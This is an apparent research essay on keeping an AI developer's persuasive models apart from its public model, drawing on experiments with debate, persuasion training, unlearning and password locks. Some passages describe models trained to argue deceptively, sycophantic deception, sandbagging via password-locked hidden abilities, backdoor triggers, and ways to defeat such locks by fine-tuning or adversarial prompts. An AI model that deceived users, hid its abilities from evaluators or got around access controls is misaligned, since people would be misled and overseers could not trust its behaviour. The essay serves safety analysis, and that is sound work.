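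The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The older-style prover didn't reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may also have lowered its score. They used small, dated models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Still, the experiment shows that the part that persuades can be separate from the part that finds the answer. It also fits the adapter design well, because Kim and Lee trained with rank-1 adapters, which are about the smallest kind.

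The method still trains a translator to deceive. In the sneaky role, a translator receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. If one translator plays both the faithful and sneaky roles, a developer that gives the public access to its clear explanations also gives them access to a model trained to deceive. Using two translators would avoid that, because the developer could keep the sneaky one private. The method also depends heavily on an answer key, because the reward penalised the faithful translator for being convincing when the solver was wrong, and a developer can apply that penalty only if it already knows the answer.

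### What a useful critic has to be good at

A critic can help a judge without being the same model as the one it criticises, provided it spots errors better than the judge does. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when critics help on programming problems and logic puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

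The last column of the table shows how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself when its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
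| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in every one, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

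Neither condition requires shared weights. The study doesn't test separation, because one model played both proposer and critic in each pairing. But a developer can measure both conditions for any critic and judge before relying on them. Kenton and colleagues offer a little evidence that a critic can learn the skill on its own. They trained Bob on true labels while a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions reasonably well, but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

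Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. So a company that only wants to check answers may just need an accurate critic that speaks once and has had no persuasion post-training.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Khan and colleagues that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The difference is probably that Khan's judges couldn't see the story under discussion and depended on the debaters for evidence, whereas Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the whole problem. Persuasive strength may therefore matter most when the judge can't check the material directly, which is also when a dishonest persuader would be most dangerous.

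### When both debaters have the same beliefs

Separate weights might also produce better opposition. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its position when the wording changed, and treated those positions as the models' beliefs. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against a model's own beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

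Two copies of one model start with the same beliefs, so if a debate assigns them opposite sides, one copy has to argue against its own belief and is less persuasive. This helps the judge when the shared belief is true, but when it is false, the weaker persuader is the copy defending the truth, and those are the cases where a developer most needs the debate to work. A critic with different weights might believe the other answer and argue for it at full strength. This is only an inference, since the questions had no correct answers. Two models trained on similar data may also share many mistakes.

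The evidence about copies is firmer for judges. In their October 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. Panels that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. One-model panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that chance could explain. In the one-model panels, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, and in the mixed panels the pattern reversed. Judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the different weights may not account for all of the benefit.

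The choice of judge also affects what kind of persuader the developer needs. Debate helped the human judges in that study, but it had mixed effects on AI judges. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates. A developer might reasonably have people judge the important cases, but it would then need debaters that are good at convincing people, which is the ability it wants to keep from the public. It could first try to get more accurate verdicts from its judges. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, with no change to the debaters.

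A persuader trained with only AI judges may still become better at misleading people. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, sneaky solutions that were harder for small verifiers to catch were also harder for humans to catch.

### Which uses of debate allow separation

**Checking outputs** is the use of debate that most easily allows separate weights. The public model answers, an internal critic reads the answer, and a judge decides whether to trust it. The public model doesn't have to argue, especially if the critic speaks only once. The developer has to confirm that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and that the judge checks the critic's claims. The developer also has to repeat those tests after updating either the public model or the critic, because a critic that found an old model's mistakes well may miss a new one's.

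If an internal critic is much stronger than the public model and is rewarded for winning, it may also talk the judge out of correct answers, as Bob did before the word limits. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree with the proposer, and they seldom invented objections to correct answers. For routine checking, letting the critic agree is better than rewarding it for winning.

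Debate research can also be done with separate models. Both debaters can be copies of the internal persuader, and neither has to be released outside the company. This keeps the equal strength and shared knowledge of self-play while the public uses a different model. However, findings about the internal persuader may not apply to the public model. To learn how honestly the public model argues under pressure, researchers have to put that model in the debate.

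Training is the use of debate in which the strong persuader and the supervised model are hard to separate. If the public model learns through self-play, its weights learn the critic's role along with the solver's. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained model can answer without a debate at the time of use, so the public never needs the critic, even though self-play has trained it into the public model's weights.

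A developer could avoid this by training two sets of weights against each other and releasing only the solver. The solver would still learn to write for a judge, but it wouldn't be trained to attack, as the critic would. No experiment described here has used this approach with debate. A developer could also have internal debaters label answers as right or wrong, then train the public model on those labels. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the labels, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better model.

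The safety case by Buhl and colleagues is harder still to combine with separation, because it relies on debate training that continues while the system is in use. It might work with two sets of weights, since its central claim is about a pair of policies, but the developer would have to keep training both together and show that the pair had reached an equilibrium. If the developer instead weakens the persuasion of a finished self-play model for release, it loses much of the support that the debate training gave. For now, a developer that wants to train its public model through debate has good experimental evidence only for a solver and critic that share weights.

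## Experiments that add persuasive ability or take it away

Separation helps only if the public model starts out weaker and stays weaker under attack. The best evidence on adding persuasive ability is a 2025 *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly all the evidence on removing it comes from studies of other abilities.

The study consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. British adults chatted by text with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The published figure of 76,977 participants counts responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling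 stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts.

### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion post-training, which aims to make a model more persuasive. The first was imitation. They took conversations from the first experiment, dropped those by the six weakest models, and estimated each remaining participant's final opinion from the issue, their starting opinion and their background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond that estimate, and fine-tuned open models on 9,270 of these conversations.

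The second method used the reward model described earlier, which the researchers made by fine-tuning GPT-4o. They trained it on conversations cut off after each turn, so that it learned to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from only part of it. At each turn, the reward model then chose one of 12 candidate replies, or one of 20 in the third experiment. This method did not change the persuader's weights.

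The reward model added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. Imitation added 0.26, which chance could explain, and using both did no better than using the reward model alone. One likely reason imitation helped so little is that a single person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was. Some of the 9,270 successes were probably ordinary conversations with people who were easy to persuade. The reward model's training data also included tens of thousands of less successful conversations.

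The gain depended heavily on the model. In the table, effects are in percentage points, and the last column is the effect without the reward model divided by the effect with it.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Share present without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 release | 8.62 | 8.89 | 97% |
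| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 94% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 89% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 release | 11.76 | 12.74 | 92% |

The small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The frontier models, which their developers had already post-trained, gained much less. Their average gain was 0.80 points in the third experiment, which supplied the figures above, and roughly zero in the second, for a precision-weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a frontier model's candidate replies may be so alike that picking the best one makes little difference.

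So a developer can keep extra persuasive strength in a separate part and never connect that part to its public service. It is less clear that the part can be small, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which is not a small model, and the adapters that the researchers trained for imitation added almost no persuasive strength. A reward model is also more portable than an adapter, because it can score replies from any model, while an adapter works only with its own base model. This reward model improved a small model that anyone can download, so a thief who took only the reward model would have something useful.

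The last column matters more for choosing between the designs. If a developer held back only a reward model like this one, the public version of a frontier model would keep 89% to 97% of full strength before anyone attacked it. At those percentages, the two designs have almost the same expected harm in the calculation above.

### What prompts and ordinary updates add

A paragraph of instructions increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did for open models. A basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could had an average effect of 8.34 points, and a prompt to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60. The next-best strategy added 1.37 points to the basic prompt's effect. Deep canvassing (listening at length before arguing) and moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values), which psychologists have recommended, both did worse than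 the basic prompt.

The information prompt seems to work by increasing the number of claims the model makes. With it, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared most, added only 0.43 points on average.

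The researchers printed the full prompt, so any user of a public chatbot can paste it in, without a jailbreak if the chatbot accepts ordinary instructions about how to argue. The developer can gate the persuasive ability added by training, but that gate doesn't cover the gain from a good prompt. The AI models that beat champion debaters in 2026 used the same strategy.

Ordinary updates can matter even more. In the third experiment, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much pre-training would add about 1.6 points to a frontier model, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. OpenAI hasn't published how it post-trained the two releases, so outsiders can't say what caused the jump. A developer could make its public model considerably more persuasive in a routine update without intending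 to.

These gains usually came with a loss of accuracy. An AI model with web search checked the persuaders' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate, but the share varied a good deal:

| Change | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | 2.2 points lower |
| August 2024 GPT-4o replaced by March 2025 GPT-4o | 12.5 points lower |
| Information prompt instead of others, March 2025 GPT-4o | 62% instead of 78% |
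| Imitation training on open models | 4.9 points higher |

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers a possible explanation: a model making many claims runs out of reliable facts and turns to less reliable ones. This tendency is a flaw in a model that the developer wants to use for debate.

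The researchers also estimated the effect of setting everything for maximum persuasion. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and the AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each, 30% of them inaccurate.

### What a thief could rebuild

The small Llama model is the best evidence that a thief could turn a weaker public model into a strong persuader, because it became as persuasive as a frontier model without any change to its weights. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could probably build highly persuasive systems this way and bypass the safeguards on commercial models.

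A thief would gain less in the frontier results. Suppose that the August 2024 GPT-4o is a developer's limited public model and the March 2025 release is its internal persuader. Without the reward model, the gap between them was 3.14 points. Adding the reward model to the August release closed 0.27 points, less than a tenth of the gap. The thief would raise the limited model from 73% to 76% of the internal persuader's strength.

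Choosing among finished replies is a weak attack, though, because it can't produce an argument the model wouldn't have written anyway. A thief who holds the weights can use reinforcement learning to change what the model writes. The researchers couldn't do that with most of the frontier models because they didn't have the weights. They also used the reward model to choose only among replies to a single prompt, and they expect choosing across several prompts to work better. The 76% is therefore more like a lower bound on what a determined thief could reach.

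Data is probably the scarce ingredient. Computing power is easy to rent, but the reward model needed tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion moved. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld nearly all the transcripts from their 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model. A developer that collects such data for an internal persuader should guard it as carefully as the weights. A big consumer service might also gather similar data from ordinary use, although few users report their opinions on a scale before and after a chat.

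A thief may not need human data to train a model to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another AI model. It became clearly better at this, and the improvement carried over to two AI models it had not practised on, though it still fell short of frontier models. Training like this may not make a model better at persuading people, since a trick that works on a small language model may not work on them.

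A bigger gap in the evidence is that no published experiment seems to have applied persuasion post-training to models as strong as those in the 2026 experiments, which moved opinion by about 13 points without such training. The nearest comparison is the March 2025 GPT-4o, which reached 12.74 points with the reward model. By that measure, the best specially assisted persuader of 2025 was about as strong as the products on sale a year later. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different issues and control groups, and the 2026 models all had the information prompt.

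So we don't know how much persuasion post-training adds to current models. If it adds half a point to a 13-point model, a thief would have almost nothing to rebuild, but separating the two models would also protect almost nothing. If it adds ten points, separation could be very valuable, though there is no evidence on whether a thief could recover those points from the public weights. I think small gains are more likely, because re-ranking produced only small gains in frontier models, but reinforcement learning could change that.

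### Refusing to persuade

A developer that wants its public model to be less persuasive than today's products has to remove some of the model's ability. The most familiar method is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples where it declines certain requests. This changes which requests the model answers but does little to reduce its underlying ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) counts manipulation among the dangerous skills that models learn in pre-training. It cites studies showing that standard safety fine-tuning hides dangerous knowledge through very small changes to the weights. The knowledge can then return through a jailbreak, or even by accident during later training.

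Willingness to persuade also seems easy to increase. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless persuasion. The model then tried to persuade people more often in most of the test's categories, including clearly harmful topics. Steering the model's internal activations without changing its weights had little effect. The test counted attempts, so it doesn't show that the model became better at changing minds. But if a stolen model is already persuasive and merely refuses, the thief only needs to get it to try.

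Refusal can also fail without any theft, because the model has to recognise a request for persuasion. The most effective instructions in the 2025 experiments mostly described good teaching. They told the model to lead with strong evidence, explain complex findings in simple terms, use analogies, correct misconceptions and cite specific studies. If a user removed the line about the persuasive goal, almost any developer would want its model to follow the rest.

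### Removing knowledge and narrow skills

Unlearning goes further than refusal because it is additional training meant to remove one ability while leaving the rest of the model intact. The developer needs a forget set, with examples of the unwanted ability, and a retain set, with examples of what the model should still do. Only a developer with separate weights can use unlearning to weaken its public model, because a single gated model has to keep the ability for use behind the gate.

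*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether abilities removed this way stay removed. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. In a parallel experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Three standard unlearning methods suppressed the unwanted ability almost completely, but it soon came back when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set, as someone who stole a model might do.

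Their most important experiment ruled out inadequate unlearning methods as the explanation. They trained a second model on no Korean data, then trained the bilingual model to copy its outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model trained without Korean.

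A developer therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour whether an ability has gone. Two checkpoints can give the same answers in every safety test even if a thief could restore the ability far more quickly in one than in the other. Tests of the public model's persuasive strength measure only what users can get from it, so the developer has to attack its own weights to learn what a thief could get.

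The third network suggests a remedy, which is to distill a model after unlearning. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning, then distilled the resulting model into a network with random starting weights. The new network kept the wanted ability and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one. The method worked less well when unlearning had damaged the wanted ability.

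Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also tested a compromise that damages the old weights and then repairs them through distillation. The damage follows

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)·θ<sub>old</sub> + α·β·N,

where θ<sub>old</sub> stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. In their main comparison α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so each weight shrank to 40% of its old value and received a little noise. More damage made the ability harder to recover, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, and it needed 60–80% of the computing.

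The results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Damage and distillation made the knowledge harder to recover under seven kinds of attack, but the model also scored 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge exam. Other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. They think the results were weaker because they did too little repair training, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. A large developer could use more text, but nobody has shown that this would bring the results up to the level of the earlier ones.

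### Removing a habit

Deception is closer to persuasion than knowledge of Korean is, because a model deceives in some situations and not in others. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove deception from two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. These models answered a question correctly when asked neutrally, but often agreed with a user's wrong answer to the same question when the system prompt instructed them to please the user.

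The researchers collected questions on which a model's answer changed under pressure, then trained the model to give its neutral answer with or without the pressure. On new questions, the simplest version of this training reduced deception from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model and from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer checking the usual benchmarks would have seen no harm.

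But the models had learned to ignore their instructions. Before the training, they kept 28 and 27 of 30 secrets that a user had asked them to keep, such as a surprise party. Afterwards, each kept two. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but now obeyed it 20% of the time. Tang and Khanna fixed most of this by adding examples of legitimate instructions and changing the existing training examples so that the model noted the pressure in its reasoning before declining to give in. Deception stayed at 2.5% and 1.0%, and the models followed instructions about as well as they had before the training.

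The repaired models were still easy to corrupt again. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples were enough:

| Model | Before any unlearning | After unlearning | After ten steps on the original examples | After ten steps on unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

These figures come from an automatic count on a slightly different set of questions, so they don't match the audited rates exactly. The attack mostly brought back deception that the models had shown before. When the researchers gave the same ten examples to the original models, those models became deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. Ordinary further training was safer, since a hundred steps on honest answers left deception near its new low level in the versions the researchers tested.

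A developer can make the removal harder to reverse by simulating the attack during training. With that addition to the simplest version, ten training steps on the original examples restored deception to only 4.0% and 10.7% in the two models. But 25 steps defeated the defence in QwQ, a higher learning rate defeated it in both models, and the hardened models ignored their context even more. Someone who steals the model file can choose the number of steps and the learning rate, so a defence against one specific attack offers little protection.

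The researchers also checked whether unlearning deception had impaired the model at harmless tasks that involve saying things it doesn't believe, including arguing an assigned side. All of these abilities except keeping secrets survived in every version they tested. So a developer could plausibly make its public model more honest under pressure and still have it argue well. Removing deception would also not remove persuasive strength, most of which seems to come from making many claims, true or false.

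### What carries over to persuasion

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model to unlearn persuasive ability and then measured the result on people. In experiments on other abilities, training a model to behave differently left the old ability easy to recover, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to persuasion. It held for a language, arithmetic, weapons knowledge and a habit triggered by a condition, in models from 100 million to 32 billion parameters, so persuasion would have to be unusual to be an exception. If a developer fine-tunes its strong persuader into a weaker public model, it should assume that anyone who steals the weaker model can recover most of the lost ability with little effort.

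The clean separation in these experiments is much less likely to carry over to persuasion. Korean and English documents are easy to sort, but persuasive conversations and good explanations both consist largely of factual claims, so it is hard to decide what belongs in the forget set. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that even dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different treatment, because models represent them differently. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), which tested the removal of whole narratives, notes that most unlearning tests cover facts or distinct capabilities. It also counts a refusal to answer as a failure. Developers should do the same for persuasion, since a model that refuses to discuss politics hasn't lost the ability to argue about it.

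Distillation may also remove persuasive ability less well than it removed Korean. The random network didn't learn Korean because the model it copied no longer produced any. But a public chatbot has to give clear, well-supported answers, and a new network trained to copy them would learn much of what makes a persuader effective. It would miss only the skills that the copied model doesn't display, such as a trained ability to pick the argument most likely to move a particular person. Removing those skills might be worthwhile, but they probably account for a small part of the 13 points.

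Persuasion is also harder to measure. Lee and colleagues could attack a model at several learning rates and score each attempt automatically, but scoring persuasion properly takes people. In the 2025 experiments, the estimate of the small Llama model's effect still ranged from 5.1 to 6.8 points after a comparison with about 7,800 responses. Repeating that comparison for seven kinds of attack, each at several strengths, would require a very large study for every release. AI judges would be cheaper, but a developer would first have to show that what persuades them also persuades people.

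The developer can avoid part of this by never giving the public model the extra persuasive ability. It can save the public checkpoint before any persuasion post-training and train the internal persuader from a copy. Someone who steals the public weights then has no suppressed ability to restore, and has to find the data and do the training. This is better than making a strong persuader and then weakening it, though the public model will still be as persuasive as frontier models are anyway.

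Only one of these experiments lowered persuasive strength and measured the change on people. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human typing speed and message length, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The models followed the length instruction so loosely that the researchers had to adjust it every day. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

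## Experiments with passwords and role prompts

An input gate leaves strong persuasive ability in the public model but unlocks it only when the input contains a secret password or a role prompt like those in the debate experiments. The evidence on how reliably such gates work comes from experiments that locked other abilities, such as programming, answering multiple-choice exams and recalling medical knowledge.

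Someone who can only query the model has to guess the password, extract it, or find other text with the same effect, but anyone with access to the weights can retrain the model until it no longer requires the password.

### How to train a password lock

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, weren't trying to protect anything. They wanted models with deliberately hidden abilities, to see whether a safety tester without the password could find them. Their recipe has four steps:

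1. Fine-tune a capable model to do a task as well as it can.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to attempt the same task.
3. Collect answers to the same problems from both. Put the password before and after each problem that has a strong answer, and leave it out where the answer is weak.
4. Fine-tune the original capable model on the mixture.

If x is a problem and p the password, the training data are

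{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(p + x + p, strong answer)}.

The result is one set of weights that answers like the weak model by default and like the strong one when the prompt contains the password. In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers put a wrong password in the prompt, which taught the model to respond to the correct password rather than to any unusual text. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

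### Retraining the lock away

Anyone who could fine-tune the model could easily remove the locks. The table shows how many good demonstrations Greenblatt and colleagues needed to restore most of the hidden performance without the password.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | Often one |
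| Explaining a bug in code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Few, but a clear gap remained |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

The exam questions probably needed so many demonstrations because a single-letter answer gives the model far less to learn from than a long one. Demonstrations from the strong model closed the gap on bug explanations. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the unlocked model did better than Llama but stayed below its full strength.

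Training that unlocked one skill also unlocked others. After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of maths, the model regained its ability in the other areas too, and a model locked on both code and maths regained both after training on one. This happened even when each area had its own password, though on the exam questions the effect varied by subject. So a separate password for persuasion wouldn't stop a thief from unlocking it by retraining the model on another skill locked the same way.

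A thief with no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can score the model's answers. This recovered most of the ability in coding and bug explanation. It worked badly in maths when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which almost never solves a problem, because there were almost no correct answers to reward. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations first helped a lot. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, found that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning was reliable even when the supervisor couldn't fully check the answers. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, this restored 88% to 99% of full performance.

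These locks were weak because they were added by fine-tuning finished models. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start of training. Unlocking then took two to four times as much data, which is still not much.

### A more resistant lock

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) strengthened the lock in *The Elicitation Game* with a method called circuit breaking. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used a version of it that starts from an ordinary password lock and adds a second round of training. Let h be the model's internal state at some layer and h<sub>0</sub> the state before this second round. The training minimises

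α · max(0, cos(h, h<sub>0</sub>)) without the password, plus |h − h<sub>0</sub>|² with it,

averaged over the middle layers. The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. So without the password the model's internal state moves far from anything it used to compute, and with the password it stays put. The constant α needs care: if it is too large it destroys the authorised mode, and if it is too small the lock stays ordinary.

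The hardening protects the lock against simple edits to the model's activations. Tan and colleagues note that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to those activations, largely failed against the hardened lock in the 2025 study. In their own tests on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, correcting one number at one layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on ordinary locks, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed in all 15 runs on hardened ones. A second method, which also needs the weights, fully restored the locked ability with both kinds of lock.

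Prompting and fine-tuning gave less clear results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) attacked both kinds of lock in two versions of Mistral. The figures show accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | Access needed | Ordinary lock, base model | Ordinary lock, chat model | Hardened lock, base model | Hardened lock, chat model |
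|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | Query | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | Query | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | Weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Tuning selected attention heads | Weights | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the ordinary lock, a user with a good prompt recovered more of the locked ability than a thief who fine-tuned the model. This need not contradict the 2024 results, because these were multiple-choice tests, where Greenblatt and colleagues also needed hundreds of demonstrations. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Hardening the lock with circuit breaking made the chat model more resistant to every prompt, but one of the two prompting methods still recovered as much from the base model as before. On this evidence, I wouldn't treat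 circuit breaking as protection against theft, though it may make it harder for users to unlock a chat service with prompts. *Locket* also reports that circuit breaking reduces ability on tasks that were supposed to stay unlocked.

### Guessing the password, or getting around it

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a lock for real access control, with a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt as the key. They trained Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to prefer a detailed answer to a restricted question when the key was present and a refusal when it wasn't. The restricted area was medicine in one test and facts about invented authors in the other. With Llama 3, the medical version almost perfectly separated requests it should answer from those it should refuse, and its score on a standard exam of general ability fell by only about a point.

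Guessing the exact key by brute force is infeasible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>45</sup>, ten-token keys. But other keys might also work, because the model doesn't compare strings. It has learned to react to certain inputs, and others may produce the same reaction. Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They conclude that the lock needs an exact match, but thirty failures show only that fewer than about one random key in ten would work (with 95% confidence).

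Other experiments suggest that learned locks are often looser than that. A password lock is technically a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger could set off backdoors. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, a wrong password worked as well as the right one, and part of a password recovered part of the ability. They inserted the passwords through the model's internals, but the model computes the same thing when the text is in the prompt, so typing a wrong password should work too. Their training examples had either the right password or none, so the training didn't teach the models to tell right passwords from wrong ones.

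Training on wrong passwords helps keep unwanted traits locked, but perhaps not well enough. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used this training when they locked traits such as giving dangerous sports advice behind a password, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Across six set-ups, the most effective of nine wrong passwords and three altered ones brought out much less of the trait than the correct password did. But when Africa and Holmes (2026) tested the same kind of lock on other models in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, variants of the password brought the behaviour back.

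An attacker may not need anything like the password. *Locket* tested automated adversarial prompts against a lock that makes the model refuse without the password, and they got past it in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model, feature and attack. The same prompts got past adapters attached by the server in at most 5% of attempts. Those rates overstate an outsider's chances, because some attacks could be tuned on a copy of the locked model and any reply without refusal words counted as a success, however poor. Even so, by the earlier calculation, the gated model matches separate weights only if an outsider's chance of opening the gate is below about 0.3%, and no password experiment comes close to showing that.

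Role prompts are even weaker because they contain no secret. Africa and Holmes trained models to give reckless advice only when given a plain English instruction to do so. When someone typed the instruction, 12% to 32% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful in the informative comparisons. Telling an unmodified model to hold back has inconsistent results. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four models to answer exam questions wrongly. Adding five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral 24B's from 24% to 16%.

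### A lock on persuasion

Nobody seems to have locked a model's persuasive strength behind a password and measured the result on people, so this example uses invented round numbers close to those in the 2025 and 2026 experiments. Suppose a developer's strong model moves opinion by 13 points and a small model moves it by 6. The developer collects requests for persuasive arguments, gets replies from both models, and trains the strong one to imitate the small one unless the password is present. If the training works, the strong model will move opinion by 6 points when the public uses it and by 13 when debate researchers enter the password.

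The lock has the same weakness as refusal training. If it covers only open requests to persuade, a user can ask for an explanation of one side and get the full 13 points. If it also covers explanations, the public model explains things only as well as a small model would. The developer also can't count on the lock affecting only the kinds of task in its training data. When Greenblatt and colleagues left one category of problems out of the locking data, the model was locked on that category anyway. This spread is useful when a dangerous skill is easy to separate from other skills, but the tasks closest to persuasion include most of what people pay for.

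The authorised mode also needs checking. In one task, Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on replies from Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to keep the persuasiveness and hide the harassment, but every method they tried destroyed the persuasiveness.

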